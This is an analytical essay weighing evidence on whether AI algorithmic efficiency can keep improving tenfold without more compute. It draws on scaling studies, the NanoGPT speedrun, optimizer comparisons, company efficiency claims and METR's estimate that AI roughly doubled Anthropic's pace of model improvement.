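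In its own experiments, the team tested compute-dependent methods on two sizes of nanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The methods made the smaller model worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. This difference is in the expected direction, but the team did not observe a large gain emerging with scale. FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations, so any part of the 3.5-fold gain that comes from it reflects better use of hardware, not training efficiency as forecasters define it.

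*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI by one of the paper's co-authors, discusses what the results would mean for takeoff. Josephson writes that compute-dependent advances account for "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain. He doesn't show the calculation, and the figure seems too high if gains are measured on a logarithmic scale. The paper's estimates for the transformer, mixture of experts and sparse attention multiply to a gain of between about 700 and 2,500 times, compared with 3.5 times for the compute-independent group. Compute-dependent advances therefore make up about 85% of the logarithm of the total gain.

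That is close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues reported, but the two results are not fully independent. Both depend mainly on the transformer, and the later study was designed to test the earlier one's hypothesis. Josephson acknowledges that nearly all the compute-dependent advances his team found were the transformer and its derivatives. If one invention accounts for most of the gain, we also can't tell from the data how often inventions of that size occur.

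Josephson concludes that a software intelligence explosion is harder to achieve than it might seem, because AI researchers would have to find compute-dependent advances without more compute. Tom Davidson had argued earlier that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hadn't slowed even though few companies can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that an experiment on hundreds of modern chips now counts as small for a leading laboratory but is large enough to reveal effects that academics can't see. The laboratories' experiments have grown along with their main training runs, so continued progress doesn't show what would happen if both stopped growing.

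### How much the usual measurement overstates progress

In a reply to the wider objection, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that these algorithms weaken the case for such an explosion, but thinks the effect is small. The objection concerns r, the returns to research, which forecasters often estimate by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If rising compute has inflated the growth in efficiency, the estimate of r is too high for a period in which compute stays roughly fixed.

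He illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10^25. If a company adopts it and then scales up, someone who measures the gain years later will find it close to 4-fold and credit it all to research. If training runs had stayed small, the same discovery would have produced little gain.

How much this matters depends on how often a company measures its efficiency gains. In Davidson's main example, also hypothetical, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It then uses the 2025 scaling curve to estimate that the older methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.

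To remove the effect of growing compute, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at the old scale is 2.5-fold. The usual calculation overstates progress, but only slightly. Comparing each year's methods with the previous year's counts the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM only in the year of the switch, because later comparisons are between transformers.

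His invented numbers do not unduly favour his argument. If one year's new methods steepened the scaling curve as much as the whole move from LSTMs to modern transformers did, tripling the compute would raise the gain by a factor of about 1.5. A measured gain of 3.3 (the unrounded value in his example) would then shrink to about 2.2 at the old scale. This correction is larger than the one in his example, but far smaller than the difference between 21,400 and 155.

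Even a slight overstatement of the gain can matter for takeoff, because estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, gains have to be compared by their logarithms. Lowering the gain from 3.3 to 2.5 reduces the growth rate by about a quarter, enough to lower an r of 1.25, the value Davidson fitted in 2023, to 0.95. If a company compared its methods every three months and improvements arrived evenly, the error would be about a quarter as large, and the same r would stay well above 1.

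The argument therefore depends on how companies measure their progress. Davidson guesses that they measure it every few months, based on what he would find natural and on rumours of tenfold yearly gains. He asks AI companies to publish the figures needed for the second calculation.

The little evidence available doesn't confirm the guess. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) is a rare public example of a developer measuring its own efficiency. The company fitted a scaling law to its current recipe and calculated how much less compute that recipe needs to match other companies' open-weight models. On private code, the recipe's advantage ranged from 29-fold over one DeepSeek model to 48-fold over another. On mathematics problems, it ranged from 15-fold over an Nvidia model to 127-fold over the larger DeepSeek model. The result depends heavily on the reference model, and Magic did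 not use its own recipe from a few months earlier as a reference.

Larger companies have reasons to keep such figures private. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers. An accurate curve for each generation of methods would be that kind of information. For now, nobody outside the companies can check whether a rumoured tenfold gain was measured against last quarter's methods, a rival's model or a recipe several years old.

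Even if Davidson is right about the companies, his reply applies only to their internal figures. Ho points out that existing estimates of r use the threefold yearly rate from public language models, which comes from one equation fitted to more than a decade of data. That kind of measurement is the most likely to count gains from growing compute as gains from better methods.

A public comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b resembles Davidson's second calculation. Both models are transformers, and OpenAI trained them with about the same amount of compute, so the efficiency gain between them doesn't depend on a larger training run. Ho inferred a gain of two- to fivefold a year, a range that includes Davidson's figure of 2.5. Part of that may be the Chinchilla correction, but the gain as a whole is hard to reconcile with the view that efficiency barely improves unless compute grows.

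### What researchers would look for if compute stopped growing

An extreme version of scale dependence shows what the pessimistic view implies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from the usual assumption that capability is the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute:

capability = algorithms × compute

In an appendix, they replace this assumption with a model in which algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

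capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute

Suppose compute is fixed at 100 in arbitrary units. Improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving them to 1,000 adds nothing more, because compute is now the smaller number and limits how much of the improvement can be used. Automated researchers could make enormous discoveries at that point without producing a better model. If the company then tripled its compute to 300, it could use some of those discoveries, and capability would rise ninefold to 90,000. Progress would come in bursts that depended on when new chips arrived.

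No evidence suggests that real algorithms stop helping so abruptly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is smaller at small scale, but it is still 7.9 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues write that those results show "conclusively" that the usual assumption is wrong. That is fair for the small models tested, where the two curves clearly have different slopes, but the experiments don't establish how large the effect is at the frontier.

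Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the past may be a poor guide, because researchers who expected compute to keep growing may have found methods that work best at large scale. A company that will have ten times as many chips in two years has little reason to improve small runs. It also has no reason to look for methods that would need a million times more compute than anyone has, and it couldn't test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of a fixed budget, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on what is valuable given which resources are scarce.

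If that is right, the history of scale-dependent gains is weak evidence about what automated researchers could achieve on fixed hardware, because they would be searching for something that well-funded laboratories have mostly neglected. Ho accepts that there might be many scale-independent improvements, or methods that look poor in small runs and work extremely well at the current scale, but he suspects they are hard to find because otherwise people would have found them already. The two positions differ on how hard researchers have looked for such improvements. Ho's argument is weak if they had no incentive to search, but an idea that cut the cost of every training run would have been very valuable even while compute was growing.

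Forethought suggests that a software intelligence explosion could be more likely if it starts late, because each increase in scale may open up a new set of useful methods and also makes good ones easier to recognise. If nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, which no researcher could miss. An explosion that began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might therefore find many improvements unavailable at 10^27. But this is speculation about scales that nobody has tried, and a new set of methods could just as easily turn out to be small.

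DeepSeek offers a partial test of what developers do when chips are scarce. Export controls limited its access to advanced hardware, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used 31 million on faster chips and performed about as well or slightly worse. The shortage evidently didn't prevent large efficiency gains. But Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most, such as mixture of experts, were compute-dependent and work best at scale. DeepSeek had fewer chips than its competitors but still enough for those methods to work well, so its success doesn't show what researchers would find if they had to improve much smaller runs.

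## Whether large gains are waiting to be found

The third premise is that more tenfold gains remain within reach. It may be false, because a developer who has already made several may have used up the easy ones. Nobody can test the premise directly, since the methods in question haven't been discovered, but there is some indirect evidence. A public contest recorded the results as dozens of people kept improving the same small training run. Several companies reported large gains in 2026, which supports the premise unless they were only catching up with competitors. People also learn from far less text than language models do, which suggests that current methods are far from the best possible.

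### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model can use at most about 124 million parameters per token, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and everyone trains on the same data. To go faster, contestants must therefore improve the architecture, optimizer or training schedule, or find ways to run the same operations faster.

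The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes, set by Andrej Karpathy's reimplementation of GPT-2. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer operations, with only a factor of about 1.1 from running them faster.

Taken at face value, that is a 6.5-fold gain a year. But Karpathy's version was close to OpenAI's 2019 recipe, so contestants spent the first months adding methods that researchers had already published. Spread over the years since 2019, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year at fixed data and model size, or tenfold every five years. The ideas that contestants took directly from papers and software libraries gave a combined speedup of 6.7-fold, those they adapted from elsewhere gave threefold, and those they invented for the contest gave only 1.6-fold.

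The pace also dropped. In the eight months to January 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to three, a 15-fold speedup. Over the next 14 months they sped it up another 2.1-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, even though a third of the later records relied on a new idea, compared with one of the first 20.

The record training time in the NanoGPT speedrun stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, and a commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) had thought the contest was saturated. The post is by a hobbyist who had been looking at language models for six months and then helped bring the record down to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. That took 16 changes, each saving about four seconds at most. One lets each token take in a little of the token before it, which takes less computation than using attention for the same purpose. Another resized a list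 of fewer than 100 numbers so that it no longer had exactly 64 entries, which sped up training for reasons nobody fully understands.

So a six-month plateau was weak evidence that improvements had run out. But the remaining gains were numerous and tiny, and the author doesn't expect all of them to work at larger scales.

Patel and Han measured only a 3.7-fold gain from published recipes at a similar scale over almost the same years. The contest's roughly 30-fold gain suggests that people who concentrate on a single training run can find much more than the published recipes contain. Some of the difference probably comes from contestants tuning everything to one model size, dataset and target loss. A laboratory can't carry such settings over to a model a thousand times bigger.

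By April 2026, the official history listed four of the records as joint work by a human and an AI agent. Teams had built these agents specifically for machine-learning research. One of them, Station, found that a setting had had no effect in compiled code for months, without any warning. None of the four records involved a deep new idea, but neither did most recent human records, and four cases are too few for a comparison. The records also don't show that AI can find gains with little computing, because the teams didn't disclose how much the agents used or how many attempts failed.

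### What a new optimizer is worth after a fair test

The contest's best-known invention is Muon, the optimizer behind the third record. An optimizer takes the gradient, which indicates how each parameter should change to reduce the loss, and turns it into an update. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the update for each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. One can split an update matrix M into

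M = PΣQᵀ

where P and Q describe a set of independent directions and Σ gives the strength of the update in each. Muon drops Σ and applies PQᵀ, so that a few strong directions no longer drown out the rest. Moonshot used a version of it to train Kimi K2, so a volunteer contest did contribute to a model with a trillion parameters.

It is less clear how much Muon saves. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten optimizers, including Muon, whose developers had claimed speedups over AdamW. The claimed speedup was twofold for eight of them, 1.4-fold for one and threefold for another. Most of these optimizers are alternatives to one another, so a developer can't get the gain of more than 1,000-fold that comes from multiplying the speedups together.

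The team tested AdamW and ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately. None of the others was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Muon and similar optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast in small models, but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion parameters and plenty of data.

Much of the speedup claimed for new optimizers came from weak baselines. Many earlier papers had run their baseline, AdamW, with settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 recipe. Changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which is as much as most of the papers claimed. Some researchers had also compared unfinished runs, although the ranking of two optimizers can reverse when the learning rate falls near the end of training.

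A tenfold gain takes three or four discoveries if each one doubles efficiency, but about 24 if each one improves it 1.1-fold.

However, Muon's advantage may not have to shrink with scale. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, trace the problem to weight decay, a standard step that shrinks the parameters slightly after each update. In modern models, the direction of a parameter matrix matters much more than its overall size. Weight decay affects how fast the direction changes, but only indirectly. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the size of each matrix and each update, so developers can set that speed directly. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 20% to 30% more text to match Muon with Hyperball, compared with about 10% more to match ordinary Muon. The advantage also grew with longer training. Poor control of the updates therefore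 caused part of the apparent decline in Muon's advantage with scale, and better engineering recovered that part.

The ranking can also depend on what researchers measure. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared optimizers on small models and found that AdamW beat Muon on language tasks when measured by training time, because the standard code for Muon's updates took up more than half of that time. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that a good implementation reduces the overhead to under 10%, so a large laboratory would probably avoid this problem. Even on the favourable figures, Muon, the most celebrated optimizer in years, improves efficiency by a factor of perhaps 1.3.

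### Magic's fiftyfold gain

Companies report much larger gains from combining many changes. In September 2026 Magic, which develops coding models, announced that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per token, on more than 32 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter and token, that is about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A fiftieth of that would be about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Magic puts the cost at around $500,000.

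Magic measured loss per byte, so differences between tokenizers don't matter. Its code test uses its own code and private code it acquired from startups, and its research test uses recent papers with few citations. Magic removed any test document that closely matched the training data, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the model's good results.

The choice of training data is a more likely source of the advantage. On research papers, Magic's recipe is 120 times as efficient as V4 Pro's in computer science, 48 times in engineering, 29 times in physics and 21 times in mathematics. A better architecture or optimizer should help about equally with all four, so much of this spread probably reflects how well each company's data cover each subject. Magic wants to automate AI research, and it gives low priority to local news, sports and facts about well-known people. The developer of a general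 chatbot can't do that, and would gain less from the same recipe.

The choice of test may affect the results on mathematics problems, where Magic's advantage varies most from one rival model to another. Magic tested how well its models predicted solutions written by Kimi K3. A model trained on a lot of similar machine-written reasoning would predict such text well whatever its architecture.

DeepSeek also had reasons not to minimise training compute. It used about 650 tokens per active parameter, compared with the 20 or so that the Chinchilla study recommended for ordinary transformers. This reduces the compute needed to run the model, but according to published fits of the Chinchilla scaling law, it takes roughly 1.2 to 3 times as much training compute as necessary. That can't be the main explanation for Magic's advantage. DeepSeek trained the smaller V4 Flash on a similar amount of text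 with only 13 billion active parameters, so it used even more tokens per parameter, yet Magic's advantage over that model on code is smaller, at 29-fold.

Even after generous deductions for data and overtraining, a gain of around tenfold over DeepSeek seems likely, and Magic itself claims only "more than tenfold" over leading open-weight models. The work began in late 2024 with training runs that kept failing as they grew, so Magic first had to fix bugs and numerical problems. It then made a few big bets, but most of the progress came from the combined effect of tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. Because such gains multiply, thirty changes averaging 14% each would be enough for a fiftyfold gain.

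This supports the view that many modest improvements remain to be found or combined. Magic also found that small experiments do not reliably identify such improvements. It used the NanoGPT speedrun for quick feedback, but many tricks that improved tiny models did not help large ones. Some features that most language models contain turned out to be unnecessary at large scale. Magic's largest run used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so it has not yet tried the recipe at the scale of the largest frontier runs, which use about 10^26 FLOP.

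### Catching up or moving the frontier

A company can report a large gain because it discovered something or because its old recipe was poor. Only a discovery shows that there are still gains to be found at the frontier. Readers can tell the two apart by comparing the new recipe with the best one anyone else had at the time.

Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, with changes to the architecture, optimization and data selection. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that, based on a scaling law fitted to a series of small models, the new recipe could match Meta's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. But Maverick wasn't the most efficient model available. Magic estimates that Muse Spark's recipe is 3.3 times as efficient as that of Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025. If Meta's gain was exactly tenfold, Kimi K2 was already about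 three times as efficient as Maverick.

By this rough estimate, which combines figures from different tests, about half of Meta's gain (on a logarithmic scale) brought it level with a public model. The other half took it 3.3-fold beyond that model within nine months, a rate of almost fivefold a year.

*Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot's technical report, gives a gain of about 2.5-fold over the company's previous model, Kimi K2, which was a much stronger baseline. Moonshot credits two changes to how information flows through the model, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes. At 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold gain would take about two and a half years. Some of the gain may depend on scale, since mixture-of-experts models tend to gain more in larger runs.

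| Company | Compared with | Reported gain | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Its own Llama 4 Maverick | Over 10× | About 3.3× beyond Kimi K2 |
| Moonshot | Its own Kimi K2 | About 2.5× | Possibly all of it, among open models |
| Magic | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 50× | Roughly 9× to 12× beyond Muse Spark and Kimi K3, on code |

The last entry comes from dividing Magic's 31-fold advantage over Kimi K2 on private code by 3.3 and 2.5. It is still close to tenfold, so Magic's gain isn't just due to comparison with an outdated model.

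Magic's gain could still be a catch-up gain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release their base models, so outsiders can't measure those models' losses on Magic's tests. Moonshot acknowledges that Kimi K3 trails the best closed models, but without knowing the compute behind each model, outsiders can't convert that gap into a difference in efficiency. If the leading laboratories already use most of Magic's improvements, those improvements are no longer waiting to be found. If they don't, a small company without a large stock of chips found a tenfold gain that the best-funded researchers had missed, which would be some of the best evidence yet for a large reserve of undiscovered gains.

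The first possibility seems more likely. The leading laboratories have far more researchers than Magic, and Anthropic probably needed very efficient methods to stay at the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP per model. A larger run by Magic would help settle the question. If its training recipe is also ten times as efficient as those of the leading laboratories, a run with 10^25 FLOP should produce a base model as good at code as one that those laboratories trained with 10^26 FLOP.

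Meta's example shows that a company with a poor training recipe can improve its algorithmic efficiency tenfold in under a year. Forecasts of how quickly developers behind the frontier will improve can therefore reasonably include such gains, but forecasts of what the leading developer can do next need different evidence.

### How efficiently people learn

The leader could also be far from the best possible methods. The usual argument for this compares AI training with human learning. On a common estimate, matching the brain's activity would take about 10^15 FLOP per second. A person aged 32 has lived for about a billion seconds, which gives

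10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is 1% of 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models. But estimates of the brain's computing power commonly range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, and the conclusion depends on which estimate is used.

| Brain, FLOP per second | Total by age 32 | Compared with a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10,000 times less |
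| 10^15 | 10^24 | 100 times less |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | The same |

The ratio is an efficiency gain only if the person and the model perform equally well, but they are good at different things. No human knows as many facts or languages as a large language model. On the other hand, Magic's run that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro used only a fifth of the central human estimate, and it produced a base model that predicts text well but is far from being a competent researcher.

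If training an AI that can do everything people do would take much more than 10^26 FLOP with current methods, the efficiency gap between AI training and human learning is correspondingly larger. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that training such an AI with 2020 methods would take 10^36 FLOP. On that guess, human learning was 12 orders of magnitude more efficient than AI training in 2020. Threefold yearly gains since then would have closed the gap by about three orders of magnitude.

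Comparing how many words people and models learn from avoids the uncertainty about the brain's computing power. Someone who reads or hears 50,000 words a day encounters about 580 million words by the age of 32. At about three-quarters of a word per token, DeepSeek V4 Pro's training text is some 40,000 times as long. People also learn from what they see and do, but people born blind still learn to read, write and reason, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to eyesight.

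The main objection is that evolution did part of the brain's training. Hundreds of millions of years of selection produced the elaborate structure of a newborn's brain, along with the drives and reflexes that guide its learning, and a fair total of the training would include that selection.

How much this matters depends on what the genome contains. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of data, and only some of it concerns the brain. An adult brain has at least 10^14 connections, so the genome can't specify the strength of each one. It can hold a wiring plan, a learning procedure and some innate preferences. This makes evolution look more like research into better architectures and optimizers than like pretraining. Efficiency gains are usually defined to exclude the resources spent on the research behind them. For example, the compute counted for a new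 model doesn't include the work of inventing the transformer.

The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that a far more efficient way of learning is possible. It casts more doubt on any inference about how easy that method is to find, because the only process known to have found it was an enormous search.

### A distant limit and the next step

In a 2025 forecast of how quick and how big a software intelligence explosion would be, Forethought estimated how much algorithmic efficiency could still improve once AI can fully automate AI research. The estimate was roughly 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, so even the low end would leave room for about six tenfold gains.

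Part of the estimate rests on a comparison with human learning. For gains beyond the brain's efficiency, Forethought interviewed people about how software could do better, asked them to guess how large the gains would be, and had others review the results. It calls these figures especially speculative and accepts that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range in its simulations. One critic saw no evidence in the paper about where the limits lie. That seems fair for the gains beyond the brain's efficiency, but too harsh on the comparison with human learning, which is at least an argument.

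Even with a reliable estimate of the limit, forecasters would know little about how long the next tenfold gain would take. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the algorithmic efficiency of language models improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, so at least that much improvement was possible in 2014. A forecaster who had known this in 2014 still couldn't have told whether the first tenfold gain would take two months, two years or most of the decade. Similarly, progress in the speedrun slowed in January 2025, from a 15-fold gain in eight months to a 2.1-fold gain in 14 months, although the lowest possible training time hadn't changed.

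It also matters whether a series of small improvements can lead from current methods to much better ones. Magic's tens of changes suggest that such a path exists for at least the next tenfold gain over open models. But the brain may learn in a way that has little in common with a transformer. In that case, both views Byrnes describes could be partly right. Researchers could be close to the best that transformers allow, while a different kind of system could be thousands of times more efficient. Progress might then slow for years until somebody found the new approach, and knowing the size of the gap would not help predict when.

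A limit on efficiency gains is more useful to a forecaster if it is close, because it then rules out large bursts of progress however fast research goes. Greenblatt expects six orders of magnitude of progress in the first year after full automation, which would use up all the room for improvement in Forethought's lowest estimate.

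## What it takes to find the next tenfold gain

The fourth premise is that developers can find more tenfold gains without much more computing power. AI research needs people or AI agents to do the work, and chips to run experiments. Agents could multiply the work done within months, whereas a new data centre takes years to build. The premise therefore depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

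### The research equation

Economists usually describe research with one equation. If S is software efficiency and I is research input, then

growth rate of S = θ · I^λ · S^(−β)

The constant θ sets how productive research is, and the exponent β sets how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth that the same effort produces. The exponent λ, which Tadepalli calls the stepping-on-toes parameter, sets how much progress increases when more people work in parallel. It is usually below 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress.

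Suppose a company wants efficiency to keep growing at the same rate while S rises tenfold. S^(−β) falls by a factor of 10^β, so I^λ has to rise by the same factor, which means research input, I, has to rise by a factor of 10^(β/λ). Since the returns to research, r, equal λ/β, that factor is 10^(1/r).

| r | Research input needed to keep pace through one tenfold gain | Through three tenfold gains |
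|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100× | 1,000,000× |
| 1 | 10× | 1,000× |
| 1.25 | 6.3× | 250× |
| 2 | 3.2× | 32× |

A company that can't increase its research input still makes progress, but each tenfold gain takes 10^β times as long as the one before. If λ and r are both 1, then β is also 1, and after a gain that took one year, the next would take ten.

When AI systems do research, better software adds researchers, because a company can run more copies on the same chips. If AI does all the research and the number of copies grows in proportion to S, then S can replace I in the equation, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. When r is exactly 1, a tenfold gain multiplies the number of researchers by ten, which is just enough to find the next tenfold gain at the same pace.

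### Estimating r from past progress

When software and research input both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of input. To estimate r this way, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects estimates of how fast efficiency doubled in several fields and compares them with growth in the number of human researchers.

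Their doubling times vary widely. The table shows the value of r that each would imply if research input doubled every year. That assumption is only illustrative, since actual growth differs between fields.

| Field | Doubling time for efficiency | r if research input doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, training | 16 months | 0.75 |
| Language models, training | 8 months (5 to 14) | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.4) |
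| Translation, training | 4 to 6 months | 2 to 3 |
| Language models, cost of running | 3.6 months | 3.3 |

Eth and Davidson put the most weight on language models. They thought the eight-month figure was too slow because it leaves out post-training, and the 3.6-month figure too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on about six months, or fourfold progress a year. At that pace, r is above 1 unless research input also quadruples every year. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort grew.

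Algorithms outside AI give less reason for optimism. In one study, close to half of the algorithm families had hardly become more efficient over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. If AI research moved to a very different kind of system, its returns could be much lower than in the past decade.

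The published estimates of r, some above 1 and some below, assume that software improves threefold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho agrees with Eth and Davidson that this is too slow. His best guess is tenfold a year, which would multiply each estimate of r by 2.1, because the logarithm of 10 is 2.1 times the logarithm of 3. An r of 0.6 would become about 1.3, enough for progress to accelerate.

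That correction raises r too much if the calculation leaves research input unchanged. Ho's tenfold guess includes better data, and companies have greatly increased their spending on data. A calculation that includes the gains from that spending should also include the spending as an input, which lowers r again. Scale-dependent gains also bias r upward. If Whitfill's most pessimistic correction for selection bias were right, efficiency would have grown only 1.13-fold a year, and an r of 1 based on threefold yearly progress would fall to about 0.1.

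Measuring input by the number of researchers has another weakness. Laboratories hired people during those years, but they also bought far more chips for experiments, and some of the progress may have come from the chips.

### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

Whitfill, the economist who identified the selection bias, and a co-author examined this problem. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, split research input into labour L and research compute K:

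I = (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight γ sets how much compute matters, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, a company with enough researchers can keep speeding up its progress on the same chips. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research input, however many researchers there are. The next table shows how much research input rises if compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

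| σ | With 10 times the labour | With a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no increase | no increase |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 1,000× |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | about 320,000× |

The middle rows are fairly close for a modest increase in labour but differ enormously at a million times the labour, so a company could add a lot of labour before discovering which row it was in.

The value of σ also changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 if compute and labour matter equally. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

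Suppose σ is 1, researchers and experiment compute have equal weight, and each year the number of researchers doubled while experiment compute grew fourfold. Research input then grew about 2.8-fold a year. Threefold yearly software progress gives an r of 1.1, well below the 2 required for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware, while tenfold progress gives 2.2. With these numbers, whether progress accelerates on fixed hardware depends on which estimate of past progress is right.

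People who expect labour to replace compute argue that more researchers could plan experiments better, choose the most informative ones and run them at a smaller scale. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. After a tenfold efficiency gain, a company can train ten times as many models of a given quality on the same chips.

Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test an idea in a large run. A company normally uses an efficiency gain to improve its best model. If experiments have to resemble that model, each one takes as many operations as before, and the gain doesn't increase the number of useful experiments. Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers need experiments near the frontier or can learn what they need from models of a fixed quality.

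Small experiments would get around the problem if their results carried over to full scale. A company could then replace each full-size test with a thousand tests a thousandth of the size. But many tricks that helped Magic's tiny models did not help large ones. AI researchers might still be better than human ones at predicting which results will carry over. If they kept improving at this, the same chips would yield more and more useful experiments.

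A shortage of computing power could limit more than experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also list the inference compute needed to run AI researchers and the compute needed to train new models as possible constraints. An explosion happened in 85% of Tadepalli's simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, but those simulations leave out limits on both experiment and training compute, so the figure depends on the assumption that the sceptics are wrong.

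### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its compute per employee by σ%. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that decade, and companies used far more of it per employee. These changes led to an estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggested that labour and compute were easy to substitute for each other.

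Their second model replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. Because training runs kept growing, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet wages made up a shrinking share of costs, as one would expect if staff could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

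The second estimate has a serious flaw, which the paper acknowledges. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for each company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes.

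The first estimate uses somewhat better data but ignores the growth of frontier models, which is the sceptics' main concern. It is also less stable than the paper suggests. Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks give qualitatively similar results, and most do. σ is 1.49 when the data cover only the years since 2020, and 2.30 when they cover only DeepMind. But calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

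In both models, headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. A better test would look at a company whose research labour suddenly increased while its compute kept growing as before.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 AI agents may have created that situation at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there, from August to October, and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

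METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to that date, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current speedup, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably influenced the start of it in late 2025. AI on its own was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Staff described "signs of life" that this might change soon.

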